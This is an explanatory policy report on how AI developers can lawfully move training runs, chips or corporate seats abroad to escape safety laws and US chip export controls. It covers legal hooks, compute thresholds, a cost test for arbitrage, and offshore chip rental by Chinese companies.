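# Moving AI development out of regulators' reach: jurisdictional and infrastructural arbitrage, and how far it can be detected

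## What oversight of AI development attaches to

Governments oversee AI development through laws that each cover only certain places, companies, sales or goods, so a developer can sometimes arrange its business to fall outside one country's rules. *Jurisdictional arbitrage* means choosing where an activity legally takes place so that stricter rules do not apply to it. *Infrastructural arbitrage* means choosing where or how to place physical inputs (chips, buildings, power) so that monitoring does not reach them. Both differ from evasion, in which a developer breaks a rule that does apply and hides the breach.

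Safety laws and chip export restrictions both give developers a reason to move. California, New York and the European Union have passed safety laws for companies that build the most capable models. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to keep them from developers in rival countries, especially China. Most recorded cases of relocation concern the chip restrictions.

### What a training run uses

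To train a large model, a developer runs an enormous amount of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, a little at each step. This takes specialised chips, a data centre to house and cool them, a lot of electricity, and staff to write the code and monitor the run. The processing capacity is usually called "compute". *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which serves the developer OpenAI, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with more than 200 megawatts of capacity. The paper classes a 100-megawatt site as large but no longer big enough for training at the frontier. Engineers can start and supervise a run over a network, so a company can keep its staff in one country, its chips in another and its registered office in a third.

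*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) points out that regulators care about compute because they can see and count it. Data and algorithms are much harder to observe.

The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The speed of a chip is a separate quantity. US export rules measure it as total processing performance (TPP): operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, a 2023 chip that still serves as the common yardstick, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the specification in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That gives

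TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Multiplying speed by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 runs about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8 bits, so the product is about the same. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their 8-bit speeds.

California and New York set their main threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU sets one at 10^25. A single H100 running at its rated speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second would take about 1,600 years to reach the American threshold. Ten thousand of them would take 58 days, and in practice perhaps two or three times that, since no real run keeps every chip fully busy. The same cluster would pass the EU's threshold in two or three weeks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at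 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so ten thousand H100s would be only about 0.06% of it.

### Four legal hooks

A legal hook is the fact that brings an activity under a rule. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hooks that international law recognises. A state may claim authority over conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there, and over its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. AI law also relies on market access and control of the supply chain.

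Territory is the simplest basis for oversight. A country can regulate any data centre on its soil, whoever owns it. The EU, for instance, requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy use. Inspectors can visit the building and courts can order the seizure of its contents, but these powers do not extend to data centres in other countries.

Oversight based on a developer's nationality or seat still applies when the developer moves its machines abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data on a valid legal demand, even if the servers are abroad, and Richardson and colleagues note that China also has laws reaching its companies' data overseas. They suggest that a government could go further and use its cloud companies to keep records and enforce rules inside foreign data centres. To escape this kind of oversight, a developer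 has to move the company itself and possibly change its cloud provider too.

The EU AI Act attaches to market access. Under Article 2, it applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The place of training doesn't matter either, so a developer that trains in Abu Dhabi instead of Frankfurt can still avoid the Act only by giving up European customers. The same article exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the European Commission's guidance repeats this exemption. A model that a company trains abroad and keeps there for internal work therefore stays outside the Act, however capable it is.

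Export controls work through the supply chain by attaching to goods and following them across borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the US controls, regulates chips leaving the United States and, through the foreign direct product rule, many chips that were never there. The rule applies if a chip was made with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them, and is going to a country or company that the rule covers. The seller then needs a US licence even for a shipment between two foreign countries. The rule reaches so many chips because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes, and its plants depend on American tools.

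Controlling where a chip goes does not control who uses it. In 2023 the US extended its chip controls to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, observed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company barred from buying chips could still log in to a data centre in Malaysia or elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, US rules as of April 2026 generally permitted Chinese companies to use cloud compute abroad. A US rule on remote access followed in November.

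A hook gives a government a legal claim, which falls short of control. Several governments may have claims on the same data centre, and Richardson and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing agreements. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows that a country's claims through its companies can differ widely from its claims through its territory. The report records nine positions in the AI supply chain held by companies based in Switzerland, but only one from activity on Swiss soil. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its companies and four through its territory. The Swiss government would therefore have to work mostly through companies, while the Vietnamese government would have to work mostly through sites.

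### The three safety laws

California's SB 53, the first of the American state laws, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53 after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
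|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hook | No territorial clause; in practice, probably the developer's presence in California | Development, deployment or operation at least partly in New York | Placing the model on the EU market |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 FLOP for the extra duties |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
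| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force, December 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |

SB 53's heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those above the compute threshold whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. This last duty applies whether or not a model is sold, so it covers internal use that the EU Act mostly does not.

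It is unclear how far SB 53 applies outside California. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a sufficiently large model, and does not mention where the training takes place. But California courts generally presume that state law does not apply beyond the state's borders, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A San Francisco company that trains its models in Texas would probably struggle to argue that the law does not cover it, since it makes its decisions and publishes its documents in California. A company with no presence in the state would have a much better argument.

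New York's law has an express territorial limit, but it is broad, since deploying a model in the state is enough for the law to apply. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement naming certain owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The legislature dropped two stronger provisions from the original act, an annual independent audit and a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Congress could still override both state laws, which the White House was urging it to do in March 2026.

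The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, the provider of such a model must notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, without delay. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it against theft. The Act's timetable set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

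### Where the world's AI compute sits

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies on customs records, which work well here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Using the same data, 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of those chips are less powerful.

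The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese AI systems as a lower bound, because the count includes only verified systems and China discloses little. But the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the count missed many systems. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

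Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that, as of July 2026, more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction, three of them in China. Together they held about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. This implies a world total of some 44 million, well above Stanford HAI's 17.1 million. Growth explains part of the difference, since Stanford HAI estimates that capacity multiplies 3.3 times a year. Liang's count also includes unfinished sites, so neither total is precise. Monitoring only these very large sites would miss the other 73% of compute.

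The Gulf and Southeast Asia currently have a small share, though they often come up in discussions of relocation. Countries other than the United States and China hold about 18% in total, and the EU alone had a little under 5% in 2025, according to an estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The Gulf states, Malaysia and Singapore split the rest with Japan, India, Britain and others.

Large AI data centres are planned in countries where the main cloud companies offered little or no access to Nvidia's main AI chips in 2023. In October of that year, Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed the regions where six large cloud companies offered these chips. None of the UAE's three cloud regions offered any. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia each had one region that offered a 2017 model. Singapore had five regions with these chips, two of which offered the more recent A100. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*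 now lists an announced 5-gigawatt project in the UAE, three in Saudi Arabia totalling 3.5 gigawatts, and planned sites of several hundred megawatts in Malaysia. At Abilene's ratio of roughly two kilowatts per chip, 5 gigawatts would run about 2.5 million chips.

Announced capacity may not end up in operation, and the war with Iran has made the Gulf projects riskier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that before the war a data centre in the UAE took about 22 months from approval to operation, compared with 24 in the United States. In their model, a prolonged war would push the UAE from first to sixth among ten countries for returns on a data centre. Alexander (2026) is more optimistic in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*.

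None of these shares shows who uses the compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes this limit in its own country rankings, because many systems are available remotely through cloud services. The host country may also not be the only one with a legal claim. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number but 48% by investment value. For projects with a reported AI use, the share by value was 56%. The data stop in 2024, investment is a rough proxy for compute, and projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator, so the true figure could be quite different. Whatever the exact share, if a developer moves its work from Texas to a Gulf data centre run by an American company, the United States can still claim jurisdiction through the operator's nationality, even though the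 work has left its territory.

### Safety oversight and export denial

Safety oversight like SB 53's applies to developers that a government is content to let operate. They keep their chips but must provide information, make plans and report promptly when something goes wrong. Export denial applies to another country's developers and succeeds if they have less compute. A Chinese laboratory could publish an exemplary safety framework and still be unable to buy Nvidia's best chips.

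Developers also face very different incentives under the two policies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime. That is $1.5 million a day, more than the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. On those numbers, moving a data centre to avoid the Californian law would make no financial sense, even if it worked. The EU's fines are much larger, but moving the data centre does not avoid them. Developers subject to these laws can comply and carry on as before, whereas a developer under export denial has to do without the restricted chips or find a legal or undetected way to use them.

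This partly explains why the record is so lopsided. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) recounts how smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of advanced chips since US controls on them began in 2022. Such cases are good evidence on whether chips can cross borders unnoticed, but weaker evidence on how many developers would leave a country over its safety law. Estimates based on them would probably be too high while those laws mainly require documents and reports. A law that capped the size of training runs, or required a licence for them, would be much more like the chip controls, because a developer refused permission at home would have the same reason to look for compute abroad as one that cannot buy the chips.

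## When moving counts as arbitrage, and when it works

Companies put data centres abroad for land, cheap power and quick permits as well as lighter rules, so relocation alone is weak evidence of avoidance. Scholars of tax and financial law have worked on the same problem since the 1990s, and their definitions apply to AI with small changes.

### Definitions and a test

The tax scholar Victor Fleischer wrote one of the standard articles on regulatory arbitrage. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), parties engage in it when they rearrange a transaction so that the law burdens it less, although in economic terms it stays much the same. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, repeats Fleischer's example of a company that would be best governed under Delaware law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, which leaves its business unchanged.

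According to *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (Riles, 2014), arbitrage requires that the two versions of a product be close substitutes and that the difference in law be stable and large enough to cover the cost of exploiting it. A financial swap booked in Dubai is worth as much to an investor as one booked in New York. Likewise, a training run in Malaysia can produce the same weights as a run in Texas. Riles distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between countries' laws, from categorical arbitrage, in which a firm puts the same activity into a different legal category, as when an investment business does a bank's work without legally being a bank.

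An AI developer engages in jurisdictional arbitrage when it changes where some activity legally takes place, a stricter rule stops applying as a result, and the change itself breaks no law. This can happen without moving any machines. Pollman recounts how Facebook rewrote its terms before the EU's data protection law took effect, so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users.

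Infrastructural arbitrage reduces what a regulator can observe, though the law may not change. A developer that builds a data centre in a country with no register of them is harder to observe, even if its home country's law still covers it. If that law requires the developer to report the site and it doesn't, this is evasion rather than arbitrage. Smuggling is also evasion, because it means moving goods across a border in breach of a rule that applies.

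In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a move counts as arbitrage. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Arbitrage can also be harmless. Riles gives the example of national accounting practices that differ only out of habit, where avoiding the difference may do some good.

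Ordinary siting is the remaining category, and a simple test separates it from arbitrage: would the developer have moved if the rules were equal? Let *k* be the extra cost of the foreign site, including the cost of moving, and let *r* be the regulatory cost that the move saves. The developer moves if *r* is greater than *k*. If *k* is negative, the foreign site is cheaper anyway and the developer would have gone there under equal rules. So a move is arbitrage when

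0 ≤ *k* < *r*.

Suppose a foreign site costs $30 million more to run over its lifetime and the move costs $20 million, so *k* is $50 million. The developer will move to avoid a rule that costs it $60 million, but not one that costs it $40 million. If cheap power instead makes the foreign site cost $80 million less to run, *k* is minus $60 million and the developer will move whatever the rules are.

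The test classifies moves by motive, which matters for policy since equalising the rules would bring back only the developers that moved because of them. But a developer that left for cheap power may be just as far out of the regulator's reach as one that left to avoid a law.

Outsiders rarely know *k*, and a company has good reason to explain a move by electricity prices instead of law. Partnoy (2019) argues in *The Law of Two Prices* that intentions and expectations should still count in judging regulatory arbitrage. Timing is some evidence of intention, as is a move to a place with higher ordinary costs. Some cases will stay ambiguous. Before the war with Iran, a data centre in the UAE was slightly quicker to bring into operation than one in the United States, so a developer could have chosen the UAE for speed alone. A Chinese company that rented restricted chips in Malaysia in early 2026,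 when US rules generally allowed this, is a much clearer case of arbitrage, because under equal rules it could have bought the same chips and run them at home.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that arbitrage defeats oversight depends on five premises:

1. Rules differ between places.
2. The developer can move the inputs at a bearable cost.
3. The move detaches the legal hook.
4. The regulator cannot see the new site, or cannot reach it.
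5. The host state tolerates the activity.

Rules obviously differ today, but the first premise is open to doubt because the differences may not last. A data centre takes about two years to build, and a government can change its rules faster than that. But Partnoy explains why such gaps tend to persist. In ordinary arbitrage, buying and selling push two prices together until the opportunity disappears, but trading doesn't close a regulatory gap. If capital rules bring the cost of holding a $100 share to $101, and an equivalent derivative costs $100.50, the 50-cent difference will remain however many traders switch, unless a political decision removes it.

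Governments could make that decision together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) recommends international harmonisation to keep cloud companies and developers from moving to places with lower standards. Riles doubts that this works well, because harmonisation is contentious and countries that adopt common rules at different speeds create new gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists further drawbacks, including lost sovereignty, less regulatory experimentation and long negotiations. The first premise therefore seems likely to hold for some years.

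However, rules can differ without costing developers much. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. That is less than a large American data centre loses in half a day of delay, at roughly $1.5 million a day. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. If they are right, *r* will shrink for laws that mainly require documents, and developers will have less reason to move. Cheaper paperwork would not help a developer if the law forbids it to train its model or buy its chips.

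The second premise, bearable cost, can't be taken for granted. Legal differences are everywhere, but companies exploit only some of them, a fact Pollman thinks scholars have neglected. Pollman argues that laws come bundled with workers, investors and reputation, so a company can't choose a country's light regulation without accepting the rest of what the country offers. Amazon, for example, invited cities across the United States to bid for its second headquarters and received many lucrative offers, but chose the expensive Washington and New York areas (it later dropped New York after local protests).

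This is good evidence about headquarters and weaker evidence about chips. A developer can keep its researchers in San Francisco and send only the computing abroad. It can also build its next data centre elsewhere instead of moving an existing one. If world computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, everything running today will be less than a third of the total in a year. Research can move too when the rules forbid it outright. Pollman describes how Amazon shifted its drone development to Canada and Britain while American regulators restricted test flights, and Bitcoin miners took machines abroad after China banned mining. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* expects mobility to grow as AI agents do more of the work, since they can switch data centres more easily than employees can change countries. It concedes that managers, shareholders and the need to do business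 in major markets still tie companies to places.

The third premise often fails, because a law that applies through nationality, sales or the supply chain still applies after a developer moves. The EU AI Act is the clearest example. But a broad law can contain duties with a narrower reach. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, point out that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training done elsewhere. A developer may therefore gain by training outside the EU even if it sells its models in the EU. Google did much the same with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where its fair-use defence succeeded, and European readers could still use the service.

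The fourth premise combines two claims, one about whether a regulator can detect AI development abroad and one about whether it can act on what it finds. A 100-megawatt building is hard to hide, but finding it doesn't reveal whose model is running inside. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that regulators use cloud companies to keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules, but a cloud company may itself relocate. Officials also can't enter a foreign site without the host's consent. A regulator can therefore detect development that it can't control, and how often it manages either depends on the method of detection.

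The host state may refuse to cooperate with the developer. It has its own citizens to protect, and a government that needs American chips has reason to consider what the US government wants. But relocation brings the host investment and jobs, while much of the harm may fall on other countries. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, gained well-paid jobs and exports, and was then encouraged to lower its requirements further at other EU countries' expense.

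The developer's home country can also bear the costs. Traders in a London subsidiary of the American insurer AIG helped bring the company close to collapse in 2008. Riles reports that their trading was largely beyond the reach of US insurance and finance regulators, but American taxpayers were exposed to $182 billion.

The argument needs all five premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of holding in some case, and the chances were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. The true figure would be higher because the chances are not independent. For example, a host state that welcomes a developer is also unlikely to help foreign inspectors. Which premise is weakest depends on the law. For SB 53 it is the second, because compliance is cheap compared with moving, and for the EU Act it is usually the third. Both of those premises would easily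 hold for a cap on training runs that applied only to domestic data centres, and whether moving worked would then depend on the last two.

### Ships, satellites and internal models

If a data centre is on a ship in international waters, its host state is in effect the state whose flag the ship flies. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is generally subject only to that state's jurisdiction. Panama and Liberia, among others, register many ships for foreign owners, so a developer would have some choice of flag. The fifth premise then depends on whether the flag state would tolerate the activity.

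Moving AI chips onto a ship is jurisdictional arbitrage if the developer would have stayed on land under equal rules, and ordinary siting if it went to sea because seawater is a convenient coolant. Even when the move is arbitrage, the developer escapes only the rules that depend on where its computers are. It still has a nationality, its chips still fall under American export rules, and European law still covers its sales to European customers. The ship also needs fuel, spare parts and a fast data connection, all of which come from land.

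A developer has less legal freedom in orbit than at sea. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and each state must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. Only a state involved in the launch can register the satellite. An American company that launched a data centre from Florida would therefore remain under American law unless it changed its nationality or its launch arrangements. Those changes, rather than the move to orbit, would alter which law applied.

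No inspector can visit a satellite to count its chips or check what they are running. A developer that chose orbit to avoid inspection would be engaged in infrastructural arbitrage, even though the legal basis for regulating it would be unchanged. Choosing orbit for the constant sunlight would not count as arbitrage, but it would make inspection just as difficult.

Yew and colleagues read the EU AI Act as covering AI that is placed on the EU market, put into service there or deployed from there, or whose output is used there. A model that a company trains outside the EU and uses only to speed up its own research there meets none of these conditions. The Act might apply if the model writes code for a product that Europeans buy, because the code could count as output used in the EU. Recital 97, which guides the Act's interpretation, would exclude a developer's own model only if the internal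 use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

Training a model abroad may make no difference under EU law. The Act's research exemption applies in Frankfurt as well as in Abu Dhabi, so a developer could stay outside the rules without moving its chips abroad. If so, the case is closer to Riles's categorical arbitrage and doesn't meet the definition of jurisdictional arbitrage. The remedy would be to amend the exemption, since tracking the chips would achieve nothing. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers internal use. A Californian developer that wanted to escape it would probably have to move the company as well as the training run, which would be jurisdictional arbitrage in the full sense.

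### How regulators respond

So far the rules have stood still while the developer moved. Lancieri and colleagues describe a game in three steps, in which governments also react. (They call relocation "evasion", but they mean lawful moves of the kind called arbitrage here.)

A government first regulates conduct on its own territory, where it has police, staff and courts and can find violations easily. Each company then complies, leaves the market, or moves the regulated activity to a laxer country while hoping to keep its customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the moves or extends its law across the border.

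Congress passed the US CLOUD Act in response to a federal appeals court ruling that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in European data centres to the FBI. US and EU competition authorities took a similar step when they began to prosecute foreign cartels that raised prices in those markets.

Companies can see the third step coming, which affects what they do in the second. Lancieri and colleagues give no equations, but the earlier example shows the effect. Let *p* be the probability that the government extends its law soon after the move and wipes out the saving. The developer now moves only if

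*r*(1 − *p*) > *k*.

With *r* at $60 million and *k* at $50 million, the developer would move only if *p* were below one in six. A credible threat to extend the law would therefore keep this developer at home, even if the government never carried it out. The threat deters much less when *r* is very large, as it is for a developer that cannot buy the chips it needs. If *r* were $1 billion and *k* stayed the same, the developer would move unless it thought an effective extension was at least 95% likely.

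Lancieri and colleagues consider relocation fairly rare, partly for this reason. They support this with examples but do not measure how often firms relocate. The game can end with no regulation, general compliance, some firms complying while others relocate, or firms leaving the market.

Governments don't always extend their laws abroad, because when other governments do the same, the rules start to conflict. Companies then have to build separate versions of a product and lose economies of scale. Internationally, this leads to one of four arrangements: tolerable differences between national regimes, negotiated harmonisation, one jurisdiction's rules applied everywhere, or fragmentation into separate markets. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation among allies, because governments see the technology as a matter of national security. The chip controls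 fit that prediction well. They also expected the chip shortage to be easier to solve than the data shortage, but this looks less certain, since the United States was still tightening access to chips in late 2026.

### Race to the bottom or Brussels effect

If companies can move, governments may compete for them by weakening their rules, which is usually called a race to the bottom. Company law offers an example. Inference Magazine reports that Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes, used to require unanimous shareholder approval before a company could leave. In 2022 the legislature lowered this to a simple majority. Tesla and SpaceX have since reincorporated in Texas, and other companies have chosen Nevada.

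Lancieri and colleagues see campaigns against privacy protection and safety laws as the start of such a race in AI. They note that technology companies cited international competition when they pressed California's governor to veto a safety bill in 2024. A large country could also be the haven in this race, even the United States, which has 72% of the world's AI compute. In a summary on the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest that President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded several federal AI safety measures, may have served as an invitation to move operations there.

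The opposite prediction is the Brussels effect, in which companies follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several. Apple put USB-C sockets on its iPhones worldwide after the EU required them, though it could have kept the old connector outside the EU. Lancieri and colleagues say the effect requires a large market with a capable regulator, customers who will not go elsewhere, and a product that is hard to split into regional versions.

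*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that a law with a wider territorial scope makes the effect more likely, because it covers more of a company's business. It judged the scope of the AI Act, then a proposal, too narrow to be ideal for the effect. Since then, Apple and Meta have both held back AI models from Europe and blamed regulatory uncertainty. A company that can delay a European release doesn't have to apply European rules to the rest of the world. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation and think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely, because other governments have too much at stake to let the EU set the rules.

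The two predictions are partly compatible, because the Brussels effect depends on customers, who stay where they are, while a race to the bottom depends on production, which can move. One developer could train its model under the lightest rules available and document it to European standards for sale everywhere. The EU therefore has a strong position when it makes rules about finished models. Market size gives a government much less leverage over training itself, or over models that never reach a customer, so a race to the bottom is the more plausible prediction in those cases.

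### Evidence from data centre openings

Few studies measure whether laws move computing. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) do so for laws that restrict sending personal data abroad, using a panel of 195 countries from 2010 to 2024 (2,925 country-years). They took data centre openings from a commercial property database and used a language model, with manual checks, to grade the strictness of each country's law on a seven-level scale. They compared countries that had adopted a regime at least as strict as the EU's with countries that had not yet done so or never did.

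On average, adoption preceded an increase of 0.83 new data centres per country per year, about 36% above the earlier level. (The paper's text gives roughly half a data centre, which does not match its table.) The standard error is 1.25, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to +3.3, which is compatible with a large increase, no effect or a decrease. The evidence is stronger for countries with above-median GDP, which gained about 1.2 more sites a year, with a standard error of 0.34. Poorer countries showed no measurable effect.

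Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain how a burdensome law could attract data centres by treating it as a quota that requires companies to do at least a certain share of their computing domestically. If domestic computing costs 20% more than foreign computing, raising the quota from 10% to 30% increases the average price from 1.02 to 1.06 times the foreign price. With the model's returns-to-compute parameter set to one half, total computing falls by about 7%, but domestic computing nearly triples.

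They also checked whether the new sites had been diverted from neighbouring countries, by adding up openings in the other countries of each adopter's region. The total stayed flat around the date of the law, which is evidence against displacement within the region. As they acknowledge, the test cannot detect a shift between distant regions such as the EU and the United States, so it would miss a developer's choice between Texas and Abu Dhabi.

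The study is evidence that law can influence where companies build, at least in large economies. It is little help in predicting how developers would respond to a safety law, because data transfer laws pull computing into a country, while the worry is that safety laws would push it out. Its outcome measure is the number of buildings, so a site with 100,000 advanced chips counts the same as a small one, and the model leaves out the special hardware that frontier training needs. The property database may also be missing state-owned facilities, which is a particular problem for the Gulf.

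In one of the study's checks, data transfer laws had no visible effect on where companies built cryptocurrency data centres, which handle no regulated personal data. Such laws might also have no effect on where companies train AI models if the training uses little personal data. To test AI safety laws in the same way, researchers would need figures for computing capacity by country and many countries that adopted laws at different times. The existing safety laws are too few and too recent for such a test.

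## Renting computing power in another country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in Malaysia or Singapore without smuggling anything or hiding its identity. Offshore rental is the clearest case so far of lawful arbitrage in AI, and the regulator eventually responded by extending its rules abroad.

### Why renting was legal

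BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover exports of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion, a written answer on how the rules apply, which concluded that the regulations do not cover providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains the reasoning behind similar opinions on software. A company exports software if it sends the code abroad or lets people abroad download it. But BIS has taken the view that no export occurs if foreign users only log in to a program on an American server and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

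A customer who rents a chip sends in data and instructions and gets the results back without ever possessing the chip. When the job is a training run, the results include the model's weights, which the customer can copy home and run on other hardware. This makes renting a chip a close substitute for owning one when training a model.

Renting advanced chips was less restricted than buying them. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the buyer is in a third country. BIS restated this in May 2026, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia as examples. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore buy a server containing the chips only from a licensed seller, but it could rent the same server from a Malaysian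 owner without anyone applying for a licence.

One exception came in May 2025, when BIS warned in a policy statement that suppliers might need a licence if they knew both that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The rules still did not cover ordinary commercial training.

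### What Chinese companies rented

In the best-known case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in early March 2025, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives of training data, the Wall Street Journal reported that June. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it back to China. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and did not identify the company. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, and had not yet identified a breach. In July, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. The rule covers chips that leave the country, so it would not have affected the engineers.

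Larger companies were doing the same. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese owners. Its sources, also unnamed, said the practice had grown since April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Data centres in Singapore and Malaysia had grown quickly because of this demand. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China.

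The Wall Street Journal described an Indonesian case that month in more detail. The telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 server racks, holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the intended user was INF Tech, a company in Shanghai. INF Tech said it followed US export rules and did no military research. In March 2026 the newspaper reported a far larger plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani.

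These reports give specific numbers, name several companies, and fit what the law then allowed. But they are weak evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies actually rented, because most of the sources are anonymous and the ByteDance report concerned a plan. Nobody has published a reliable total.

Purchases by overseas subsidiaries raise a separate legal question. In May 2026 Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported doubts about whether Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the required licences. If they did, that is evasion rather than arbitrage. A BIS spokesperson responded that the licence requirement had been in place since 2023 and that the agency would enforce it rigorously.

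### Eighteen months without a settled rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to settle the matter with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that treated groups of countries differently. It also placed the first export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

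The rule's control on model weights indirectly affected rental. If a foreign customer trained a controlled model on rented chips and sent the weights abroad without a licence, the cloud company might have aided the violation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) therefore advised providers to ask foreign customers training such models whether they intended to export them, and to apply for a licence if the export required one.

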